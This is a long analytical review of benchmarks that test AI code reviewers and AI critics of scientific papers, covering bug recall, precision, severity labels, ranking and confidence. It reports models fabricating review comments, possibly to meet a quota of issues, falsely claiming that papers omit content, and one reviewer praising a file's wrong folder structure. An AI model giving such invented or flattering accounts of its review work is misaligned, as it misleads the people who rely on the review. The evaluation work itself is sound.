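The developers of CR-Bench have given opposite answers. In March, Pereira, Sinha and colleagues (2026), in *CR-Bench*, concluded that self-criticism finds more bugs at the price of many more useless comments. In November, the same group found that it improves both. Claude Sonnet 4.5 served as a judge in both papers, so its ratings are the closest comparison:

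| Model and paper | Known bugs found: one pass → with self-criticism | Comments rated useful: one pass → with self-criticism |
| --- | --- | --- |
| GPT-5.2, March | 27.0% → 32.8% | 83.6% → 66.1% |
| GPT-5.2, November | 26.4% → 32.2% | 81.7% → 89.5% |
| GPT-5-mini, March | 18.4% → 27.6% | 74.3% → 47.7% |
| GPT-5-mini, November | 21.3% → 28.2% | 74.8% → 78.5% |

The gain in bugs found is nearly the same in both papers. The effect on useful comments has reversed.

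A change in the judge's prompt may explain the difference between the March and November results. In March, the prompt defined noise as any comment that was incorrect, irrelevant or not actionable. The main prompt in November, the "balanced" one described earlier, defined it much more narrowly. But a more generous judge should have raised all the ratings, and those for a single pass barely changed. In November, the researchers also tried a "strict" and a "lenient" prompt, neither of which narrows the definition of noise in this way. Self-criticism raised the share of useful comments from GPT-5.2 under every combination of the three judges and three prompts.

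More likely, the reviews themselves had changed. The March figures imply that GPT-5.2 made about 1,120 comments with self-criticism, compared with about 1,600 in November. Both versions of the system had instructions to keep an issue when in doubt and to prioritize finding missed bugs over removing false ones. Those instructions could easily produce padding in one run and good extra findings in another.

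The November result is better supported, with four models and three judges, but neither paper directly measures false alarms. The judge's prompt contains a description of the known bug, the files changed in the fix and the reviewer's comment, but not the pull request under review. A judge can match a comment to the known bug without seeing the code, but it often has to assess other complaints by whether they sound sensible. If self-criticism produces more convincing false alarms, the share of "useful" comments will rise. The safest conclusion is that a second look finds more bugs, and that its effect on false alarms is still unknown.

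### Fabricated comments

In *SWE-PRBench*, Kumar (2026) tried to separate false comments from correct ones that human reviewers hadn't made. The benchmark has 350 pull requests, and Kumar tested eight models on 100 of them. An LLM judge labelled each comment as confirmed (it matches a human comment), plausible (correct, but no human raised it) or fabricated (factually wrong, or about code that the model hadn't seen).

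Given only the changed code and a short summary, the models found 21% to 31% of the issues that people had raised. Across three amounts of surrounding context, 19% to 42% of their comments were fabricated:

| Model | Human-raised issues found | Comments fabricated |
| --- | --- | --- |
| DeepSeek V3 | 31% | 32% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 31% | 35% |
| Mistral Large 3 | 31% | 35% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 30% | 23% |
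| Mistral Small | 26% | 25% |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 22% | 42% |
| GPT-4o | 22% | 19% |
| GPT-4o-mini | 21% | 35% |

Across all eight models, how much a model found had almost no correlation with how much it fabricated (about −0.01). Kumar sees a clear trade-off between the two, and some pairs of models fit, such as DeepSeek V3, which both found and fabricated more than GPT-4o. But Llama found no more than GPT-4o and fabricated twice as much, while Sonnet found nearly as much as DeepSeek with far fewer fabrications. Making a single model more or less cautious involves a trade-off, but that doesn't explain why one model fabricates more than another.

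The fabrication rates may be higher than they would be in ordinary use, because Kumar's prompt told the models to aim for four to six issues per pull request. A model that found only two real problems in a small change might invent two more to reach four.

Kumar also found that every model scored worse when the prompt included more surrounding code and information about tests, while OpenAI found that access to the code base helped. These results are compatible because Kumar's models received a fixed selection of extra text, whereas the Codex reviewer could search for relevant context and run the code. Some of Kumar's models, such as GPT-4o and Llama 3.3, are also older.

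### Newer models miss less

*(When) Should a Software Factory be Lights-off?* (Yang, He and colleagues, 2026) provides the clearest evidence of progress. Its benchmark, CRBugBench, contains 1,000 pull requests from open-source projects and 800 from a large company, each with a bug that people later confirmed. The reviewer ranks its findings by severity, and only the first five count. Over five months of model releases, the share of open-source bugs caught rose from 47.7% with Claude Opus 4.6 to 71.9% with Claude Opus 5.

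The five-comment limit means Opus 5 can't have gained just by writing longer lists. It also makes severity matter, since a bug the reviewer found but ranked sixth counts as a miss. The study doesn't measure precision, so the other comments in the top five could be real bugs or false alarms.

Opus 5 caught 79.6% of the bugs that human reviewers had caught before merging, but only 64.2% of those that people found afterwards. Bugs that people miss are evidently harder for models too, and a second reviewer would be most valuable for catching these. Yang and colleagues also found that models did worse on large and varied changes, on less severe bugs, and on bugs that require reading code elsewhere in the project. On the company's code, where more bugs depended on knowledge of that other code, performance dropped by up to 25.5%. Some agents also relied on a misleading description of the change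 instead of checking it.

Higher reasoning settings also raised the catch rate from 36% to 57%, at 23 times the cost. Telling the agent to explore the code more improved performance by up to 5.8% for 10% more money, while using a team of several agents improved it by 4.7% at more than five times the cost.

### Why the benchmarks disagree

It would be wrong to conclude from these studies that AI reviewers went from finding a third of all flaws to finding 72%. The benchmarks ask for different things:

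| Benchmark | What the reviewer should find | What counts as finding it | Best single system |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| CR-Bench-v2 | One bug that somebody reported later | An LLM judge matches any comment to the bug | 34% |
| c-CRAB | Issues that human reviewers raised | A coding agent uses the comments to write code that passes a test | 32% |
| SWE-PRBench | Issues that human reviewers raised | An LLM judge matches a comment to the issue | 31% |
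| CRBugBench | One bug that people caught before or after merging | Two of three LLM judges match one of the first five comments to the bug | 72% |

c-CRAB and SWE-PRBench can count a human reviewer's request to reorganise code as a missed issue, but CRBugBench excludes such requests. Apart from Gemini, the systems tested in CR-Bench-v2 saw only the changed code and had no tools, while those in CRBugBench could explore and run the whole project. CR-Bench-v2 also excludes bugs that a model classified as impossible for a reviewer to prevent, and c-CRAB excludes issues that a coding agent couldn't fix. Both exclusions probably make the remaining flaws easier to find.

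Comparisons within a benchmark are much more reliable. The rise from 47.7% to 71.9% was measured on the same bugs under the same rules, so it reflects progress.

### What a silent review is worth

OpenAI warns that people may take a reviewer's silence as a sign that the code is fine. People can easily read too much into that silence. In *How Much Effort Does an AI Code Reviewer Need?* (2026), stronger tests rejected 18.6% of 14,446 coding-agent patches that had passed a benchmark's standard tests. Suppose a reviewer catches half of those wrong patches and never raises a false alarm. Out of 1,000 patches, it would flag 93 of the 186 wrong ones and miss the other 93, so 10% of the 907 patches it passed would still be wrong. If it caught 72% of the wrong patches, that share would fall to 6%.

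An AI reviewer can miss a mistake and even praise it. *AI Cannot Review What Humans Catch* (2026) tested AI reviewers on instruction files, which tell coding agents how to work on a project. Codex often dismissed a file in a single sentence. OpenCode and Claude wrote much fuller reviews but still caught less than 4% of what human reviewers had. In one case, a file referred to a folder that didn't exist. A human reviewer flagged the mistake, but OpenCode praised the file for getting the folder structure right.

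## When experts check AI criticisms of papers one by one, are they right and important?

In two studies where people checked each AI criticism by hand, about five in six were correct. Their importance is less clear. In one of the studies, scientists rated correct AI criticisms as significant more often than correct criticisms from the paper's best human reviewer, but their most common complaint about the AI criticisms was exaggerated severity.

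### 2,960 criticisms of 82 papers

Kim and colleagues chose 82 papers from *Nature* and its sister journals: 38 in the physical sciences, 30 in biology and 14 in health. The journals had published the official reviews, and the pre-review manuscripts were still online, so human and AI reviewers could judge the same text.

The AI reviewers were GPT-5.2, Claude Opus 4.5 and Gemini 3.0 Pro, run in December 2025 (newer models have since replaced them). Each could open the paper's figures, supplementary files and code, run programs and search the web. The researchers blocked the publishers' sites so the models couldn't look up the published reviews.

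Forty-five scientists then rated the criticisms of papers in their own fields for correctness, significance and evidence, spending about three hours on each paper. A criticism was "significant" if it would help improve the paper, "marginally significant" if it was worth leaving in the review, such as pointing out a typo, and "not significant" if it was better taken out. Each scientist also picked the best and worst of the paper's human reviewers.

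In the table, the first column averages over papers and the others pool all the ratings.

| Reviewer | Correct | Significant, if correct | Not significant, if correct | Correct and significant |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Best-rated human | 92.3% | 53% | 16% | 50% |
| Worst-rated human | 79.1% | 38% | 32% | 33% |
| GPT-5.2 | 86.2% | 68% | 8% | 59% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 83.7% | 65% | 9% | 55% |
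| Gemini 3.0 Pro | 81.9% | 66% | 7% | 54% |

The AI reviewers were wrong more often than the best human, but a larger share of their correct criticisms were important. Overall, a larger share of their criticisms were both correct and important. When Kim and colleagues also required sufficient evidence, 60.0% of GPT-5.2's criticisms met all three criteria, compared with 48.2% of the best human's. The other two models' rates were not significantly different from the best human's.

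The best-rated human is a demanding standard for correctness because the same scientist who rated the criticisms also chose the best reviewer, and presumably tended to choose someone whose criticisms had seemed correct. An editor can't pick a reviewer that way in advance. The AI criticisms were also long, and their main points often had several parts, so the rule of rejecting a criticism at the slightest doubt may have affected them more. The scientists could also tell which reviews were AI-written, which could have biased their ratings in either direction.

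About 26% of the AI criticisms were unlike anything the paper's human reviewers had raised. Scientists rated 81.8% of these correct, compared with 84.4% of those that a human had also made, a difference that could be due to chance. So a benchmark that counts an AI criticism as false because no human made it will usually be wrong about it. Among the correct criticisms, 57.6% of those that no human had made were rated significant, compared with 63.5% of those that a human had also made.

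Some of the criticisms identified problems a human could have found but rarely has time to look for. In a paper on using neural networks to model electrons in solids, GPT-5.2 compared an equation in the text with the written algorithm and the submitted code. It found that readers couldn't tell which version of the method the authors had run. The scientist who rated this criticism was impressed, and admitted to not regularly checking code because it takes so long.

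### What the five-item limit does

The AI reviewers had instructions to list at most five major issues, or none if the paper had none. The human reviewers had no such limit, and they also pointed out typos and asked for small clarifications.

Kim and colleagues call the limit a stricter bar for the AI. For the share of criticisms that are significant, it seems more like a help. The best-rated human raised about ten points per paper, of which about five were significant. GPT-5.2 raised about four, of which two or three were. If the human had sent in only the five strongest points, the human's share might well have been higher than GPT-5.2's. An author who wants to hear about as many significant problems as possible would still be better off with the best human's review. (The limit may not explain everything, since on PeerReview Bench, an automated benchmark built from these ratings, GPT-5.4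 did no worse when it could list fifteen.)

The study can't test calibration directly because the models weren't asked to state their confidence. They were told to avoid speculation when uncertain, so they could express doubt only by leaving a criticism out. About 15% of the ratings of AI criticisms were "not correct", but nobody knows whether the models would have given those criticisms a lower probability.

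Every criticism was supposed to be a major issue, though, so each carried an implicit severity label. Scientists rated AI criticisms correct 1,166 times, and of those ratings, 770 called the criticism significant (66%), 305 marginal (26%) and 91 not significant (8%). By this standard, the "major" label was right about two-thirds of the time when the flaw was real. Some of the remaining third reflects differences between scientists, who agreed on the level for only 60% of criticisms. The models also had to list their criticisms from most to least important, so researchers could test that ranking by comparing the ratings of first and fifth items.

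### The complaints were mostly about severity

The scientists could also write comments. Kim and colleagues found 260 that described a weakness of the AI reviewers, and sorted them into 16 types:

| Complaint | Comments |
| --- | --- |
| Ignores what is normal in the field | 54 |
| Too harsh, out of scope or unrealistic | 46 |
| Says something is missing when the paper contains it | 37 |
| Repeats the other AI reviewers | 28 |
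| Vague or wordy, with no clear request | 24 |
| Eleven other types | 71 |

One of the 54 complaints about norms concerned a particle-physics paper from LHCb, an experiment at CERN. The researchers measured an asymmetry by fitting a curve to their data, with some of the curve's parameters fixed at values from a simulation. GPT-5.2 wrote that independent reproduction was "infeasible even in principle" because the paper didn't list the fixed values or provide the full statistical model in machine-readable form.

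The physicist who rated this criticism agreed that the information was missing from the paper but called the criticism irrelevant to this paper. CERN keeps such material internally, and authors are expected to release it only in unusual cases.

Suppose GPT-5.2 had been 95% confident that the values were missing and had called the problem major. Its confidence would have been reasonable, since the values were missing, but the severity would have been wrong, at least by the physicist's standard. So would any high probability that the flaw was both real and important. Reading the paper more carefully wouldn't have helped GPT-5.2 judge the severity, because the paper doesn't explain what CERN's collaborations usually publish.

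GPT-5.2's position has some merit. If outsiders can't reproduce a result, that hurts them even when everybody in the field accepts it. The physicist was judging what a reviewer should ask these authors to change, which isn't quite the same as judging how much harm the omission does.

Another of the 54 seems even more debatable. Claude Opus 4.5 criticised an ecology paper for using weak models to project species losses of up to 89% around the world. The factors used in the projections explained between 5% and 36% of the variation in biodiversity. The ecologist replied, "I think the AI does not understand how hard ecology is!" and called 36% impressive. That may be so, but it doesn't answer the criticism of the models that explained 5%, or show that even 36% is enough to support a global projection.

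Some of the 46 complaints about harshness aren't really about severity. For example, a paper on psychiatric disorders used a map of gene activity from the brains of healthy donors, and Claude Opus 4.5 pointed out that these disorders may change gene activity. The scientist accepted this as accurate but considered it unconstructive because the authors couldn't fix it, though a flaw that can't be fixed can still weaken a paper's conclusions.

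### How the ratings and the complaints fit together

The AI reviewers raised significant issues more often than the best human, yet they attracted many complaints about severity. Part of the explanation is that the form had no question about whether a reviewer had exaggerated, so a criticism could be rated significant even if the comments called it too harsh. For example, GPT-5.2 criticised a paper on bacterial communities for claiming a universal law on too little evidence. The scientist called this "harsh, but correct", saying that readers in the field wouldn't take the paper to be claiming such a law but agreeing that it needed clearer limits and more tests.

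There were also only 100 comments about norms or harshness, some of them about a whole review, compared with 1,377 ratings of AI criticisms. Even if each comment had been about a different criticism, the comments would cover only about 7% of the ratings. Because the comments were optional, they are better evidence of which kinds of fault annoyed the scientists than of how common each fault was.

The comments also don't show whether AI reviewers exaggerate more than people do, because Kim and colleagues sorted only the comments about AI reviewers. One scientist who found a criticism by GPT-5.2 too harsh added that it was "somewhat along the lines of Human Reviewer 2".

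The prompt may have contributed to both results. Telling a model to report only major issues pushes it towards important topics, which raises the share of significant criticisms. It also encourages the model to present whatever it finds as major.

The 37 complaints about things that weren't missing, by contrast, were false. One criticism from Claude Opus 4.5 was that a paper on air pollution lacked a correction for a known bias in climate models, but the paper described the correction and gave an equation for it. Another, from Gemini 3.0 Pro, was that a paper on a powerful MRI scanner left out its imaging methods, but the paper included them without a separate heading.

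Kim and colleagues think the AI reviewers made these mistakes because, when the files became too much to hold at once, the model summarised what it had read and lost details. This explanation fits the air-pollution case better than the MRI case, where the scientist thought the missing heading had confused the model. Whatever the cause, "the paper never mentions X" is a risky criticism, because a single overlooked mention of X makes it false.

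### Substantive and minor mistakes

Differences over a field's norms matter less when the mistakes are objective, such as a wrong formula or a table that contradicts the text. Bianchi, Kwon and colleagues (2025), in *To Err Is Human*, built a checker for these with GPT-5, in two main steps:

1. GPT-5 reads the paper and lists possible mistakes, ignoring matters of judgement such as novelty and writing quality.
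2. GPT-5 rechecks each one, drops those it now considers false, and labels a mistake "substantive" if it could change some of the results, alter their interpretation or seriously confuse a typical reader.

The researchers ran the checker on 2,500 published papers from two leading AI conferences and a journal. It flagged an average of 4.66 mistakes per paper.

They then drew 60 papers at random from those in which the checker had flagged at least one substantive mistake. It had flagged 316 possible mistakes in the 60 papers, and the researchers confirmed 263 (83.2%). They also gave their own view of whether each was substantive. For the 263 real mistakes, the two sets of labels compare as follows:

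| Checker's label | Researcher: substantive | Researcher: minor | Total |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Substantive | 62 | 14 | 76 |
| Minor | 24 | 163 | 187 |
| Total | 86 | 177 | 263 |

The researchers agreed with the checker on 82% of the real mistakes it called substantive (62 of 76). The checker gave the same label to 72% of the mistakes the researchers called substantive (62 of 86). The labels matched for 225 of the 263 mistakes, or 85.6%. Chance alone would produce 57.3% agreement, so Cohen's kappa is 0.66.

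Unlike the security scanners, the checker under-rated more mistakes than it over-rated (24 against 14), although a gap of that size could be chance.

The checker and the researcher agreed that an invalid step in a control theory paper was substantive, as it undermined three of the paper's four main theoretical results. They also agreed that it was a minor error when a paper gave the number of training steps as 500 in the text and 1,000 in a table. They disagreed about a paper that wrongly assumed the product of two positive semidefinite matrices (roughly, the matrix version of non-negative numbers) is always positive semidefinite. The checker called this error minor and the researcher called it substantive, and how much such an error matters depends on which results rely on it.

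A kappa of 0.66 is much higher than the 0.31 between two scientists rating significance in the Nature-family study, but this doesn't show that GPT-5 judges severity better than a scientist does. Severity had two levels here instead of three, and the mistakes were objective. The annotators were also the paper's own authors, who had built the checker and written the definition of "substantive" that it used.

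The annotators may also have seen the checker's severity labels, which could have inflated the agreement. Bianchi and colleagues say the annotators worked independently but don't mention hiding the labels from them. They report that annotators disagreed with one another about what was substantive but give no figure, so it's unclear how close 0.66 is to the best possible result.

The severity table also leaves out the 53 false alarms, and the study doesn't report how many of those the checker had called substantive. An author who receives a "substantive" flag therefore can't tell from the table how likely it is to be both real and substantive. If false alarms were equally common at both severity levels, about 15 of them would have been labeled substantive, and 62 of 91 substantive flags (68%) would have been both real and substantive. That share would be 48% if all 53 had the label and 82%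 if none did.

The causes of the false alarms suggest that some would have looked serious. In one case, the software that converted the paper to text dropped a square-root sign. The checker then reported that the paper misstated how quickly an estimate becomes more accurate with more data, which could easily be a substantive error if it were real.

### What the choice of papers hides

All 60 papers had at least one substantive flag, compared with about 27% of the 2,500. This selection doesn't bias the 82%, because papers without a substantive flag had none to check.

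The 72% leaves out the other 73% of papers, which could not enter the sample because the checker labelled every mistake in them minor. Any substantive mistake in those papers is therefore one it under-rated. For every 60 papers with a substantive flag, about 160 have none. Given the average number of flags, and assuming that 83% of them are real there too, those 160 papers contain about 590 real mistakes that the checker called minor.

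In the sample, the researchers raised 24 of the 187 minor labels to substantive, or 13%. At the same rate they would raise another 76 in the 160 papers, and the share of substantive mistakes that the checker labelled correctly would fall from 72% to 38%:

$$\frac{62}{62 + 24 + 76} = 38\%$$

The papers with no substantive flag are probably sounder, so 13% may be too high. If the rate is half that, the answer is 50%. An author can therefore trust a "substantive" label, once someone has confirmed the mistake, more than the lack of such a label.

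To estimate how many errors the checker misses, Bianchi and colleagues planted errors in five of their own papers. They made three altered copies of each paper, with six errors per copy, for 90 errors in all, and ran the checker three times on each copy. On average it caught 60.0% of them. It did best on mathematics (66.7%) and worst on cross-references (53.8%), but with only 90 errors split among four types, these differences could be due to chance. The researchers didn't break the results down by severity, so we don't know how many of the missed errors were serious.

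For 240 of the confirmed mistakes, the checker was also asked for a fix. It offered 207, of which 157 were right, and answered "No immediate fix" for the other 33. Bianchi and colleagues suggest that this answer may be a sign of a severe problem. That is plausible for a broken proof, and they could test it by checking the annotators' severity labels for those 33 mistakes.

### Do reviewers ever invent a critical flaw?

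*PRISM* (Phan, Huynh and colleagues, 2026), a benchmark of AI and human reviews of 600 machine-learning papers, is much more reassuring. It reports that reviewers sometimes hallucinate minor flaws, but no reviewer, human or AI, hallucinated a critical one. If that were true, an author could assume that any critical flaw a reviewer reported was real.

The result follows almost automatically from the method. A small model, Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite, first collected the flaws reviewers had raised. It then judged whether each flaw was valid and, in the same step, whether it was critical or minor. The model was told to assign a severity only to valid flaws. False flaws therefore shouldn't have had a severity, and Phan and colleagues don't explain how they came to be labeled minor.

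Even if the judge graded the severity of every flaw, the order of the questions would skew the grades. "Critical" meant that the authors would need new experiments, a revised proof or a change to their main claims, and "minor" meant that they could fix the problem by editing the text. A flaw that doesn't exist needs no new experiments, so a judge that has just rejected it will naturally call it minor. To find out whether reviewers invent critical flaws, the researchers would have to ask how serious each flaw would be if it were real, preferably before asking whether it is real.

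It is also doubtful that the judge could recognise a false flaw. Fifteen senior researchers checked its work on 25 papers and agreed with it about validity 78.2% of the time. Phan and colleagues also give an F1 score of 0.880 for valid flaws. These two numbers together are revealing. If every agreement had been about a flaw that both sides called valid, the F1 score would be

$$F_1 = \frac{2 \times 0.782}{2 \times 0.782 + 0.218} = 0.878$$

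Any flaw that both the judge and the researchers rejected would lower this maximum. The reported score equals the maximum, allowing for rounding, so the two can almost never have agreed that a flaw was false. The check therefore gives no evidence that the judge rejects the right flaws.

The judge's severity ratings agreed with the researchers' at a kappa of 0.33. Phan and colleagues add that the ratings were always within one level of each other, but that is guaranteed with only two levels. The judge may also have rated too many flaws as minor. In one paper that Phan and colleagues examine closely, it rated all 20 valid flaws as minor, including two doubts about steps in the mathematical argument, although its instructions listed methodology among the critical topics.

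PRISM's other results on severity have similar weaknesses. Its score for putting critical flaws before minor ones gives a critical flaw only twice the weight of a minor one, so bad orderings still score high. For a review with two critical and two minor flaws, a random order scores 0.92 out of 1 on average and the worst possible order scores 0.83. A review whose flaws are all at one level gets a perfect score in any order. All the reviewers scored about 0.97, which is therefore weak evidence for Phan and colleagues' conclusion that ordering flaws by severity is standard behaviour.

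Reviewer2 found the most critical flaws, with a recall of 64%, compared with 31% for human reviewers. Recall was measured against the reviewers' own criticisms that the judge had accepted, so a long review and a lenient judge both raise that figure. The AI systems were also small by current standards. Where Phan and colleagues give a model's size, it is about 8 to 14 billion parameters.

The Nature-family study suggests the opposite. Scientists gave 211 "not correct" ratings to AI criticisms, all from a list that was supposed to contain only major issues. Unclear wording or a small inaccuracy may explain some of those ratings, but not all of them. For example, Gemini 3.0 Pro falsely claimed that the MRI paper had left out its imaging methods, which would have been a very serious problem.

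## Do confidence and ranking pick out the real errors in a paper?

Ranking seems to help a little, at least for some models, but confidence is largely untested. Nobody appears to have asked a model for a probability with every error it reports in a paper and then had experts check all the errors. The closest study calculates confidence only for errors already known to be real.

### SPOT's confidence scores

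*When AI Co-Scientists Fail* (Son, Hong and colleagues, 2025) introduced SPOT, a benchmark of 83 papers from ten fields. The papers contain 91 errors that their authors had acknowledged, of which 59 led to corrections and 32 to retractions. Ten models, none newer than April 2025, read each paper eight times and listed every error they could find, with its location. OpenAI's o3 did best, with a recall of 21.1% and a precision of 6.1%. GPT-4.1, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Claude 3.7 Sonnet had recalls of 6% to 10% and precisions of about 3%.

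SPOT counts any finding that isn't on its list as false, which makes precision look worse than it is. The figures imply that o3 reported about four findings per paper, so its precision would have been only 29% even if it had found all 91 listed errors. *Beyond Imitation* (2026) reports that some reviews of withdrawn papers likewise identified a real problem that didn't match the retraction comment. Still, the incomplete list probably explains little of o3's low precision. When experts checked the findings of o3 and Gemini 2.5 Pro on four SPOT papers, they found only one real flaw that wasn't on the list, a surface area given in the wrong unit.

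One of the false findings, from o3, concerned a chemistry paper that recommended an acid concentration of 0.006 to 0.016 M in the final mixture. In the experiments, the acid was 0.2 M before the chemists added it to the mixture. The finding was that these figures were inconsistent and that the inconsistency "invalidates the universality of the claimed optimum".

Son and colleagues also report that the models' confidence was low and poorly calibrated. The models never stated this confidence, though. The researchers calculated it from the number of runs, $c$ out of eight, in which a model found a given error. Confidence is the estimated chance that at least one of $K$ attempts would find it:

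$$\hat{p} = 1 - \binom{8-c}{K} \Big/ \binom{8}{K}$$

If two of the eight runs found an error, its confidence is 25% when $K$ is 1 and 79% when $K$ is 4.

This can't test calibration because it covers only real errors. A false alarm would have no confidence score even if o3 raised it in all eight runs.

Son and colleagues compared average confidence with the share of errors the model found in four attempts, but they don't specify which $K$ they used. If $K$ is 4, the two figures estimate the same quantity from the same runs, so they would match for any model, however bad. If $K$ is 1, confidence can never exceed that share. Either way, confidence scores near zero show only that the models rarely found the errors, which was already clear from their recall.

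The repeated runs show how consistent o3 was. One run found 18.4% of the errors on average, and four runs together found 37.8%. (Son and colleagues calculate the 18.4% separately from recall, so it differs slightly from the 21.1% recall.) If every run had found the same errors, four runs together would still have found 18.4%. If all the errors had been equally hard to find and the runs independent, four would have found 56%. The actual figure is about halfway between these, so o3 found some errors repeatedly and others only occasionally. Recurrence would work as a confidence score only if false alarms recurred less often than real errors, and SPOT's results don't show whether they do.

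### SPOT errors with newer models

The study closest to a repeat with newer models is *Towards Automating Scientific Review with Google's Paper Assistant Tool* (Jayaram, Tyler et al., 2026), which used the 29 errors in equations and proofs from SPOT's mathematics and computer science papers. Gemini 3.1 Pro found 16 of them (55.2%) in a single pass. The Paper Assistant Tool, running on the same model, found 26 (89.7%). The tool divides a paper into segments, uses more computation on the difficult ones, and merges the resulting reports.

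Jayaram and colleagues compare these results with o3's recall of 21.1%, but the comparison exaggerates the progress. o3's recall was measured on all 91 errors, including 27 duplicated figures, none of which it found. Leaving those out would raise its recall to about 30%. Google also used a more generous grader, which accepted any logically equivalent description of an error. Newer models are surely better at finding errors, but the comparison doesn't show how much better.

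The test also doesn't measure precision or confidence, although Jayaram and colleagues explain why precision matters. If a model lists ten issues per pass and has a 10% chance of including the critical error each time, a person would have to check about 100 issues over ten passes to find it. Their tool removes duplicates and uses web searches to catch invented references, but they don't report how many false alarms remain.

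Authors tried the tool before submitting to two computer science conferences, in trials that used an older model, Gemini 2.5 Deep Think. Over 90% of survey respondents called its feedback very or mostly helpful, but only 55.8% at one conference and 64.8% at the other said it was mostly or entirely grounded in fact. Authors can apparently value a review that contains many false findings, perhaps because catching one serious error in time is worth the time spent checking the rest.

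### Ranking passages in FLAWS

Xi, Rao and colleagues (2025), in *FLAWS*, tested whether models rank real errors near the top. They planted errors in machine-learning papers as follows:

1. GPT-5 or Gemini 2.5 Pro lists a paper's main claims.
2. For each claim, it alters one or more passages to introduce an error that undermines the claim.
3. A fresh copy of the same model looks for the error, and the researchers discard any error it finds.

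Five models then read 713 altered papers and listed up to ten suspicious passages in each, most significant first. A model got credit if any listed passage overlapped text affected by the planted error.

GPT-5 ranked the planted error first for 9.0% of the papers, in its top three for 19.2%, and in its top ten for 39.1%. These rates are low partly because the researchers had removed the errors that were easiest to find. The rates are more useful for judging the order of the list.

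If the order meant nothing, an error that GPT-5 had found would be equally likely to appear anywhere in its list. GPT-5 listed 8.5 passages on average, so a random order would put the error first in about 39.1% ÷ 8.5, or 4.6%, of the papers. The same calculation for all five models gives:

| Model | Passages listed | Error anywhere in list | Error first | Error first if order were random |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
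| GPT-5 | 8.5 | 39.1% | 9.0% | 4.6% |
| DeepSeek Reasoner v3.1 | 7.7 | 35.2% | 5.9% | 4.6% |
| Grok 4 | 4.8 | 23.4% | 8.8% | 4.9% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 5.4 | 21.5% | 5.2% | 4.0% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 3.8 | 19.8% | 6.6% | 5.2% |

GPT-5 and Grok 4 put the planted error first nearly twice as often as a random order would. The other three models did only slightly better than random, which could be due to chance. The last column is a little too low, because a planted error can affect several passages and a list may include more than one of them.

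GPT-5's ranking is therefore useful but weak. Someone who reads only the top three passages does roughly a third of the reading and sees about half of the planted errors that GPT-5 found, so a strict cutoff would miss many of them.

None of this measures calibration, because a rank isn't a probability. Nobody checked whether the other passages contained real flaws, though many probably did, given how many real mistakes the GPT-5 checker found in published papers. If a model ranks a real flaw above the planted one, FLAWS counts that as a ranking failure.

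It is also unclear what criterion the models used for ranking. Xi and colleagues say in one place that the order reflects the chance that a passage contains a major error, and in another that it reflects significance, which could give a different order.

### Severity labels and paper quality

A reviewer's severity labels may also show which papers are weak. *Benchmarking Agentic Review Systems* (Nguyen, Hao and colleagues, 2026) compared pairs of machine-learning papers, one stronger and one weaker as judged by citations, conference decisions and review scores. The reviewer was OpenAIReview, an open-source system, running on GPT-5.5. The weaker paper received more "major" comments in 78% of pairs and more "moderate" ones in 91%, counting each tie as half. The number of "minor" comments was a poor guide to quality.

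Moderate comments did better than major ones, which is surprising because major flaws ought to matter most. There may have been too few major comments to separate many of the pairs. The result is evidence about batches of comments rather than individual ones, since a weak paper can attract more "major" labels even if several of them are wrong.

### One hundred planted errors in psychology papers

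Litvak (2026), in *How Well Does AI Peer Review Work?*, planted ten errors in each of ten psychology papers, some by changing the text and others by deleting something important. One deletion, for example, removed the explanation of how a study had calculated its main outcome. Litvak ran the systems between March and June 2026, and an LLM judge matched their findings to the planted errors. The best system caught 71 of the 100 errors, the worst caught 30, and all the systems together caught 93. Results for five of the eleven systems were:

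| System | Errors caught | Findings | Findings per error caught |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| GPT-5.5, high reasoning | 71 | 512 | 7.2 |
| GPT-5.5, no reasoning | 66 | 704 | 10.7 |
| Claude Opus 4.8, thinking | 52 | 227 | 4.4 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 42 | 203 | 4.8 |
| Reviewer3 | 30 | 125 | 4.2 |

Systems with more findings generally caught more errors, but GPT-5.5 was an exception: with high reasoning, it made 192 fewer findings and caught five more errors. Litvak warns that differences of a few errors mean little, but the extra findings brought no visible benefit.

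The last column doesn't measure false alarms, because Litvak didn't check whether the unmatched findings were right. The 441 unmatched findings from GPT-5.5 with high reasoning could be mostly real or mostly false. Litvak says measuring precision would require experts to verify each finding.

LLM judges aren't an easy substitute, for the same reason as in code review. Zubeldia and colleagues found that pairs of judges agreed closely on whether a review had caught a planted error (0.90 to 0.93, where 1 is perfect agreement), but much less on whether a flag on an unaltered paper was a false alarm (0.32 to 0.58).

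### Could agreement between systems serve as confidence?

If five of six systems report the same error, 83% confidence in it would be justified only if systems tended to agree on real errors but not on false alarms, in the right proportions. The evidence on whether they agree on real errors is discouraging, and there is little evidence on false alarms.

Nguyen and colleagues planted errors in papers from eight fields. Six models, all running inside OpenAIReview, caught between 33.0% and 71.6% of them, and 83.3% together. The researchers take the gain from pooling as a sign that different models find different errors. That is true up to a point, but if the models had missed errors independently of one another, the pool would have caught over 99%:

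$$1 - (0.284 \times 0.319 \times 0.474 \times 0.442 \times 0.546 \times 0.670) = 0.993$$

The models tend to miss the same errors, so agreement partly measures how easy an error is to find. A subtle error that only one model notices would get a confidence of 17%, even if that model had a sound argument for it. In Litvak's test, all seven errors that none of the eleven systems caught were deletions. Agreement can't reveal errors that every system misses, and it would have been a mistake to treat the lack of reports as evidence that nothing was wrong.

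Models also raise many of the same complaints. Kim and colleagues compared criticisms of the same papers and found that two AI reviewers made the same criticism of the same part of a paper in 20.9% of the possible pairs, compared with 3.4% for two human reviewers. Some of this agreement reflects real problems, but some may come from shared mistakes.

The closest test of whether agreement indicates correctness uses human reviewers as the second opinion. Scientists accepted 84.4% of the AI criticisms that a human had also made and 81.8% of the rest. Used as a confidence score, agreement with a human would therefore have an AUROC of about 0.52, barely better than chance. This may understate the value of agreement, because each human reviewer covers only some of a paper's problems. Kim and colleagues' ratings could also be used to test the more relevant question of whether criticisms from two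 or three AI reviewers were correct more often than those from only one.

Models can also share a preference that experts don't, as the LLM judges of paper criticisms did. In *LitReview Arena* (2026), two LLM judges from different companies agreed with each other about literature reviews even where they agreed poorly with experts, probably because both preferred polished writing. Models might likewise agree that a false finding is real because it is written in a confident, technical style.

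If a team instead runs one model repeatedly, the same recurrence score would mean different things for different models. Litvak ran the general-purpose models three times and found no additional errors, whereas o3's extra runs on SPOT doubled the number of errors it found. A team would have to check findings from its own setup to learn how often those with a given score are real.

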